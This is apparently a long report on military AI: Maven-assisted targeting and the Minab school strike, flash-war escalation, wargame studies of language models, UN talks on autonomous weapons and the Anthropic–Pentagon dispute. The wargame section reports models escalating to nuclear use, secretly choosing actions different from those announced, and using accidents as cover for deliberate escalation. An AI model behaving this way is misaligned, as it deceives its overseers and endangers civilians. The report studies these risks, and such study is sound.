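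The pace of the strikes is better documented. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, announced that the total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, according to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*. Vision of Humanity puts it at more than 13,000 by 9 April. The average was therefore about 460 targets a day in the first 12 days and 260 a day over the next four weeks.

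A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer on each, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners can do much of the work before a war starts. Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One, but the policy does not show how much thought went into each selection.

In an earlier exercise, in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. If that held for the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people analysing full-time. The new cell had only about 20,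 so even if they did nothing but analyse, the total amount of human analysis fell by about two thirds. Cukor was speaking loosely and not about the 2003 cell in particular, but his figures illustrate how a tool can give each analyst more time for judgement and still reduce human scrutiny overall.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials cited in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) said the missiles killed more than 150 people, including around 120 schoolchildren. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval complex, on land that had once been part of a military compound.

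Satellite images had shown for years that the school was now separate, with walls, its own entrances, a playground and sports markings. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that some American analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

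Officials at first played down the role of AI, telling The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a human one of a kind common in war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources.

Later accounts described a larger role for Maven. People involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's report, stresses that Bloomberg did not describe the software as ordering or carrying out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had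 made the final decision. His assessment is consistent with the rest of the account.

The March and autumn accounts are compatible. People let a record go out of date, the software passed the error on, and some of the staff who could have caught it apparently trusted the recommendation. But this does not establish that AI caused the deaths. The same record could have misled a planner who had never used Maven. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because targeting databases lacked its new address. Maven may have made people less likely to notice the mistake, because it cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes.

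Staff cuts may also have mattered. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike, and linked this to cuts to their team and decisions about its role. According to Michigan Public (2026), Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply scaled it back in 2025. A better model would not have replaced this check if commanders did not think the check was worth the time or staff.

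A United Nations fact-finding mission held the United States responsible. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, because American forces had neither updated their information about the school nor confirmed that it was a military objective. It called this reckless and more than negligent. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd that killed 22 civilians, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Central Command denies responsibility for that strike, and the State Department rejected the mission's findings. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October.

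### Whether the same tools could spare civilians

Minab also gives a reason to use more software. Seeing that the school was separate from the base required no secret intelligence, only a comparison of new images with old ones. People cannot do this for every site. Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from the company's satellites. Software could compare the images and alert a person when a playground appears at a supposed barracks. The Decoder describes another proposal, to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

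Such a check has to use different information from the system that proposes the targets. If both rely on the same outdated database, both will repeat its errors, and the officer will have even less reason to doubt the result. The software must also identify objects in images accurately. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Those figures are old for this technology, and CSIS describes large improvements since. They also measure object recognition, whereas the mistake in Minab was in the record of what the building was.

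A more accurate system could still harm more civilians if an army used it to attack more targets. Suppose an army strikes 100 targets a day and 2 percent of them are mistakes, or two a day. If software halves the error rate but lets the army strike 1,000 targets a day, it will make ten mistakes a day. Supporters could answer that a faster campaign might end sooner. That would help if the army had a fixed list of targets, but not if it kept adding new ones to match the pace of its strikes.

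An army could test how well its officers review targets by running an exercise with known errors planted in the target list, such as a school labelled as a barracks. It could randomly assign officers to review the list with or without the software's recommendations, and with either two minutes or half an hour per target. The share of planted errors each group caught would show how much the recommendations and the time limit affected judgement. Records from real operations are harder to interpret, because an officer who rejects almost nothing may have an excellent list or may be approving targets without checking them. To judge the effect on civilians, investigators would also need the number of civilian deaths, per strike and in total, from campaigns with similar targets and weapons.

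## Language models in simulated crises, and the fear of automatic escalation

Software such as Maven speeds up an army's attacks. An enemy that expects such fast attacks has a reason to respond faster too, and this could lead to a flash war, which would move too fast for people to stop. No flash war has happened, so the evidence for the danger comes mainly from historical episodes and from experiments in which language models play national leaders in a crisis.

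### How a false alarm could become a war

Suppose a country has 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack, which gives its leaders some time to check whether an alarm is real. If its enemy acquires weapons that arrive in five minutes, leaders who wait for confirmation may lose the missiles they need to retaliate. They could avoid this by letting a computer retaliate as soon as sensors report an attack, but then a faulty sensor can trigger a real one. The enemy's computer correctly detects that attack and retaliates. Each country automates for fear of being slower, which is the race argument applied to response times. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), AI may both shorten the time available to respond and make failures harder to address.

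The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that waiting is dangerous. A country with submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days later, so it has time to check whether an alarm is real. A country that keeps a few missiles at known sites is under more pressure to act quickly. Speed matters most for defences that are useless unless they fire at once, such as the guns on warships that already shoot at incoming missiles automatically. A flash war therefore seems more likely to start with conventional weapons, though two nuclear powers that accidentally began fighting might go on to use nuclear weapons.

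### The Flash Crash and Stanislav Petrov

The stock market's Flash Crash is the usual example of machines escalating against one another. On 6 May 2010 an investment company used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures in an already volatile market. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, and prices collapsed, though none of the programs' designers had intended this.

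A flash war would be harder to stop than the market crash was. The Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. In a war, nobody has the power to pause both armies or cancel a missile strike. But a flash war would probably also start less easily, because trading programs deal with one another all day, while two countries' missile forces may go decades without firing a shot.

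The usual example of a person catching a machine's mistake is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a warning centre when satellites reported five American missiles on their way. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right, as sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm.

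Petrov could not have launched anything, however. If he had reported a real attack, senior officers and the Soviet leadership would have had to decide what to do, and the radar would have shown nothing. His reasons were also simple enough to program, and software that required confirmation from radar would have rejected the alarm too. Petrov later put his confidence at about 50–50, so another officer might well have reported an attack. His case is a better argument for giving someone time to doubt an alarm than for believing that human judgement is generally superior.

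The decision that people fear handing to a machine is closer to one made on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how American warships dropped low-explosive depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. It was out of radio contact, parts of it had reached 60°C, and its crew did not know whether a world war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Their agreement would have been enough on any other submarine there, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

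### What haste would cost

Suppose two hostile countries each have one false alarm a year, or 20 between them over ten years. If people recognize 99 percent of false alarms as false, the chance that they get all 20 right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance of at least one unjustified attack. If haste lowers their success rate to 90 percent, that chance rises to about 88 percent.

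An unjustified attack becomes a war only if the other side retaliates. The table shows the chance of at least one such war in ten years.

| | The other side answers half of unjustified attacks | The other side answers automatically |
|---|---|---|
| **People catch 99% of false alarms** | 10% | 18% |
| **People catch 90% of false alarms** | 64% | 88% |

With these numbers, haste in judging alarms does far more damage than automatic retaliation. Better sensors could bring the chance of an unjustified attack back to 18 percent, but if people catch only 90 percent of false alarms, the sensors would have to cut those alarms from 20 in ten years to about two.

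Software could also help people judge alarms. If a program and an officer each catch 90 percent of false alarms, and either can stop the launch, together they catch 99 percent, provided their mistakes are unrelated. An officer who defers to the program won't catch the false alarms it misses, and automation bias makes deference likely.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats alarms as independent, although one flaw in a satellite could cause many of them. As a rough check against history, sixty years at this rate would bring 120 false alarms. People who caught 90 percent of them would have had almost no chance of avoiding an unjustified attack, while people who caught 99 percent would have had a 30 percent chance. No country has launched a nuclear attack in response to a false alarm, so serious alarms have probably been rarer than this, or people have caught more than 90 percent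 of them.

### Wargames between language models

Experiments can partly test whether a machine in charge would hold back as Petrov did. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests. In each simulation, a single model played the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every leader chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers did not tell the models that the world was simulated. They tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began peacefully, and ran each combination ten times. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

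All five models escalated at the start, and none clearly tended to de-escalate later. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the peaceful scenario rose from about 10 to 26. The countries also kept building up their militaries, even though they could have disarmed. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one, and GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2 percent of its actions. But a raw version of GPT-4, without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, did so in about 7 percent. It once justified a strike by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now several generations old.

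Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in the tournament described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the crisis and predicted the rival's next move. Each then announced what it would do and secretly chose its actual action, which could be different. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won.

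At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games. Threats of strategic attack, which would destroy cities, occurred in 76 percent. (King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the 95 percent figure for nuclear threats, but Payne's paper reports it for actual use.) When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

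GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used nuclear weapons every time and won three quarters of its matches. A developer who tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that its caution made it safe.

Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going further than the model intended, and the opponent could not tell that this was a mistake. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents. In one, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into an attack on cities. Some models used their own accidents as cover for deliberate escalation. These accidents are the closest parallel in the experiments to the false alarm in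 the flash-war argument, but the experiments do not test the effect of speed, since turns had no time limit.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, used single questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a nuclear power had to decide how far to escalate. The researchers varied the country and the wording, then asked each of eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

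Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

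The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, so a leader who asked twice could get a nuclear threat and then a call for restraint. Consistency would not make the advice safe, because the most consistent model in the crises, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended a nuclear strike most often.

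### Comparison with human experts

None of these three experiments had people make the same decisions, so their results cannot show whether models are more aggressive than human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, a new AI weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the teams had to recommend a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, each simulating whole teams of experts.

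GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models were more likely to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon, which made them look more cautious than the experts. But both versions of GPT-4 were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets automatically, which made them look less cautious. Among teams that had taken de-escalatory steps before the misfire, 73 to 86 percent of the simulated teams chose aggressive ones afterwards, compared with 65 percent of the human teams, which is already a high rate. The gap between the human teams and GPT-4 was within the margin of error.

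The models were poor at simulating particular people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to discuss their options. This is a serious flaw in a simulated crisis team, because a real one may depend on one person objecting, as Arkhipov did.

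### What the wargames can show

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, object to treating games between models as evidence about human crises. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), they write that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, with players whose careers and culture have shaped how much risk they will take. They argue that games between models provide data only about the models. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that abstract games reveal little about how real crises escalate. These objections are a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do, but they matter less for predicting what advice a model might give a president.

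Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and far less is about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because a threat works only if an enemy believes it. A model trained on these texts may learn the threats but not the doubts that officials keep private. If so, the same problem would arise when the model is used to advise officials outside the game.

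The rules of the games are a more damaging problem. Payne's game rewarded escalation with territory, and some of its scenarios recommended escalation outright. One warned of an imminent nuclear attack and stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". All three cases of all-out nuclear war occurred in this scenario or in another where defeat meant the end of the state. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, went further by giving the models a board game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. The opponent could not retaliate, and the instructions did not mention civilians.

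GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, which makes it possible to see how much the task matters.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Jensen and colleagues** | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| **Payne** | Lead a nuclear power through a game of up to 40 turns | 64% of games |
| **Touchent** | Advise a player who is expected to win and whose opponent cannot retaliate | 93–100% of answers, depending on scenario and language |

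A long game gives a model more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. But a model that used one in 2 percent of its decisions would do so in only about a third of 20-turn games, so the rules and wording probably explain much of the difference. Payne's 95 percent is therefore poor evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. It is better evidence that a model can lose its restraint when the situation seems to reward aggression, as a real crisis might.

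Small changes in wording also affect the results. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs when prompted in English and 17 percent when prompted in Japanese. In Japanese, it often raised moral objections that the prompt had not mentioned. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as good news. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the company Mistral, and asked it to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted. Its average escalation score fell 57 percent and its nuclear strikes stopped. Making its answers less random lowered the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature.

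Their result shows that a careful user can make a model calmer, at least in a game. They tested only one model, though, and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved any of their other aims. A hawkish official can also change the prompt to encourage aggression, and a tense situation report can have the same effect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method can yet verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic decision to escalate. How often a model escalated in tests does not guarantee what it will do in a crisis that nobody has tested.

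How models behave in simulated crises could matter even if they never get near a launch decision. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, but he added that models already advise human strategists and that he expects them to do so more. Military trainers are also experimenting with models. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame about NATO's defence of the Arctic in which AI played the enemy. A model that advises or trains officers can influence which options they consider normal, even though it cannot start a war by itself. Jensen and colleagues worry that models which suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats more acceptable.

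### Commitments to keep nuclear decisions human

By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that people would stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The seven were the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024.

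The other two are Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would follow standing orders.

Such commitments are hard to check because inspectors can count missiles but can't tell from the outside whether a computer waits for an order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if a nuclear attack killed its leaders, and the public learned of it only after the country collapsed. Perimeter reportedly left the final step to a small crew in a bunker. Some of the people who worked on it argued that it made war less likely, because leaders who knew retaliation was certain had less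 reason to act on a doubtful alarm.

A promise about the launch decision also leaves out most of the steps before it. A government could keep the promise while software detected the attack, judged whether it was real and recommended a response, and a president with five minutes left approved the recommendation. The promise does not cover the conventional weapons that might start a flash war either. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people actually work with the software, both for military decision support and for systems close to nuclear weapons.

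## Attempts to require human control of weapons: the UN talks and the Anthropic contract dispute

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but no treaty requires a person to approve attacks with other weapons. Diplomats have discussed one since 2013 under the CCW, the UN convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The United States relies on an internal Pentagon directive. In a 2026 contract dispute, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes, and the government tried to shut the company out of military work.

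### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has separate protocols for different kinds of weapons, and each state chooses which to join. In 1995 its members banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Campaigners often cite this ban as a model for autonomous weapons, but blinding lasers were easier to ban because armies lost little by giving them up. Autonomous drones, by contrast, can hit targets when jamming defeats remotely piloted ones.

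CCW members agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they went further and asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature", wording repeated in United Nations (2025) documents. The result could therefore be a binding treaty or only a declaration.

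The experts took years to settle even a provisional definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Nothing in the draft is final until states agree on everything. The definition matters because a ban based on a narrow one can cover very few weapons. In 2018 China proposed to count only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop after launch and that could learn on their own, which would leave nearly every drone in Ukraine outside a ban.

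In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 CCW members, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' count (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

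### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. Its 128 member states agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some states had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). According to Jurist, the approved final document postpones the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the experts finish drafting in 2028.

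The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member formally objects. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Either country alone could have blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, doesn't mention the second group. If all 98 were CCW members, they would make up 77 percent of the membership, enough for a two-thirds majority if the convention allowed one. Support for a treaty in principle was broader than support for starting from the existing draft, on which 66 members, or 52 percent, had said by August that they would negotiate.

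Because protocols are optional, the United States and Russia could have let other countries write a treaty and then refused to join, but they still had reasons to block it. A treaty influences how other countries judge a weapon, and can make allies reluctant to host the weapon and companies reluctant to supply its parts. Over time, some treaty rules also become customary law, which applies even to states that never signed.

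Thöni called the outcome a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". It is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now draft a whole instrument and not just its elements. However, this is the third mandate since 2021 to leave open whether the instrument will be legally binding, and weapons are changing faster than the mandates. In roughly the two years that the experts have been given, the war in Ukraine went from an alleged test with ten quadcopters to Russian raids on Kyiv by jet-powered drones with autonomous guidance.

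### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed rules for such a treaty in 2021. The rules would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. The rules would also limit how long a weapon could operate, over what area and on what scale, and would require a person to be able to supervise it and switch it off in time.

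The table applies these rules to some weapons and software that armies already have.

| Weapon or software | Result under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| **Ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles at sea** | Legal, within limits |
| **Drone that attacks anyone in an area** | Banned, because it targets people |
| **Drone that searches a city for propane tanks** | Illegal, because the tanks are not military by nature and civilians are nearby |
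| **Drone that keeps following a vehicle its pilot chose** | Not covered, because a person selected the target |
| **Software that proposes targets to an officer** | Not covered, because an officer approves each target |

There are two main arguments for banning autonomous attacks on people. The practical one is that software cannot reliably recognize civilians, surrendering soldiers or the wounded. That may change as software improves, so someone who accepts only this argument should prefer a demanding test to a permanent ban. The ethical argument is that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is. But the ICRC would let an autonomous weapon attack a tank with its crew inside, even though the attack would kill them. The proposal therefore makes more sense as a way to protect people whom software is likely to misjudge than as a rule against machines killing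 people.

An army at war may find the requirement for supervision the hardest to accept. An operator needs a data link to call off a drone, and jamming often cuts that link. A drone could instead switch itself off after ten minutes, or when it left a certain area. This would limit the damage from a mistake, but nobody could stop the mistake.

### Judgement before launch and control after it

Whether such a drone would be acceptable depends on what "meaningful human control" requires. The British campaign group Article 36 popularized the phrase in 2013, and the ICRC uses it. American officials prefer the word "judgment". The experts' draft combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Reaching Critical Will reports that delegates argued over what this meant.

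Suppose an officer watches a stretch of the front for a day, sees only enemy vehicles, and sends drones without a data link to attack vehicles there for 20 minutes. The officer has exercised judgement, perhaps carefully, but has no control over the drones after launch and can't call them off if a family drives into the area in the twelfth minute. By contrast, an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer described doing with Lavender, has the power to refuse but has used hardly any judgement.

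A useful legal standard must rule out both failures. It could specify what an operator must know about the target and the weapon, how much time the operator must have, and how late in the attack someone must still be able to stop it. The term "context-appropriate" is vaguer, which makes agreement easier but leaves each army to decide what is appropriate.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia has a reasonable argument that existing law applies to every weapon. Armies may not target civilians, cause excessive civilian harm or use weapons that cannot tell civilians from combatants. If the attack on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia was unlawful, it would have been just as unlawful with a piloted drone. New rules might also outlaw a weapon that would have killed fewer civilians than an artillery shell, and a government that ignores the present rules may ignore new ones.

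Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Those laws rely on a commander to judge whether an attack is lawful, but set no limit on how long a weapon may keep searching for a target as that judgement goes out of date. It may also be hard to hold anyone criminally responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who expected a drone to hit a tank may have had neither if it hit a bus instead.

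A treaty would add little where an army deliberately attacks civilians, which is already a crime, but it would be more useful where a commander acted in good faith and the machine made a mistake. A court may struggle to decide whether the commander took enough care, but it could more easily decide whether a drone searched for longer than the treaty allowed. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued before the conference that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

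### Checking software, and going around the consensus rule

Even if every major power agreed on such a treaty, inspectors usually could not tell from the outside whether a drone waits for approval, as is also the case with nuclear launch systems. Even an honest inspection could be out of date after the next software update. An antenna does not prove that a drone waits for a pilot's approval, although a drone without an antenna, like the one that Ukraine says hit Zaporizhzhia, clearly cannot.

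Limits on where and how armies use weapons are somewhat easier to check than limits on their design. Investigators can establish that a drone hit a car in a city, but they must still show that software chose the car. A treaty could require each army to keep a record of who approved an attack and to produce it after a suspicious strike. An army could forge the record, but the requirement would at least stop it from benefiting just because the explosion destroyed the evidence in the drone.

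A weapons treaty can exist without inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining it. Such a treaty can restrain governments that want to comply, but it does little to reassure a government that suspects its enemy of cheating. In the race argument, that suspicion can be enough to make both sides automate their weapons.

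Governments that want a binding treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, so that Russia and the United States could not veto it. States banned anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. There is enough support to try, since 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and only three, including Russia, voted against it. But the states that voted for it were agreeing to more discussions, not committing to join a treaty.

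The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties. The landmine ban still helped to shrink production and trade, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia didn't join would probably face the same problem, especially in Ukraine, which wants drones to make up for its shortage of soldiers. A treaty outside the CCW could therefore have stricter rules but less effect on the armies that matter most.

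### What the American directive requires

American policy does not require a person to choose every target, though journalists often say it does. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can apply that judgement when they decide how, when and where to use a weapon, and the weapon may then select targets without them.

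The directive does require developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input from an operator. Significant changes to the system, including changes from machine learning, require new tests. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before deployment. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

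The rules do not apply to cyberweapons, mines or software that is not part of a weapon, so a program such as Maven can influence thousands of attacks without going through the review. The Pentagon must tell Congress about waivers and, within 30 days, about changes to the directive, but it does not need Congress's consent for either. This became important in the dispute with Anthropic because no American statute bans autonomous weapons in general, so a promise to use AI only for "lawful" purposes does not rule them out.

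### The dispute over Claude

Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from emails and testimony in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

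In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. A better model could resolve his objection about reliability, but the one about surveillance would remain until the law changed.

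In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk" and bar it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services for national defence. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

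Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

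Negotiations continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation that same day.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so the dispute reached two courts. Anthropic challenged the designation under the first law before Lin in California. Challenges under the second go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

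| Date in 2026 | First designation (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second designation (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| **March–April** | Lin blocks it temporarily on 26 March | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend it on 8 April |
| **August–September** | Lin rules it unlawful on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upholds it, 2–1, on 25 September |
| **October–November** | An appeal by the government was expected | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case; no decision by 20 November |

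In April the appeals court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The United States had begun bombing Iran the day after Trump's order.

Lin's August ruling depended partly on whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the Pentagon was already using. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a deployed model, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First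 Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law they had used concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and she also found that Anthropic did not fit that definition.

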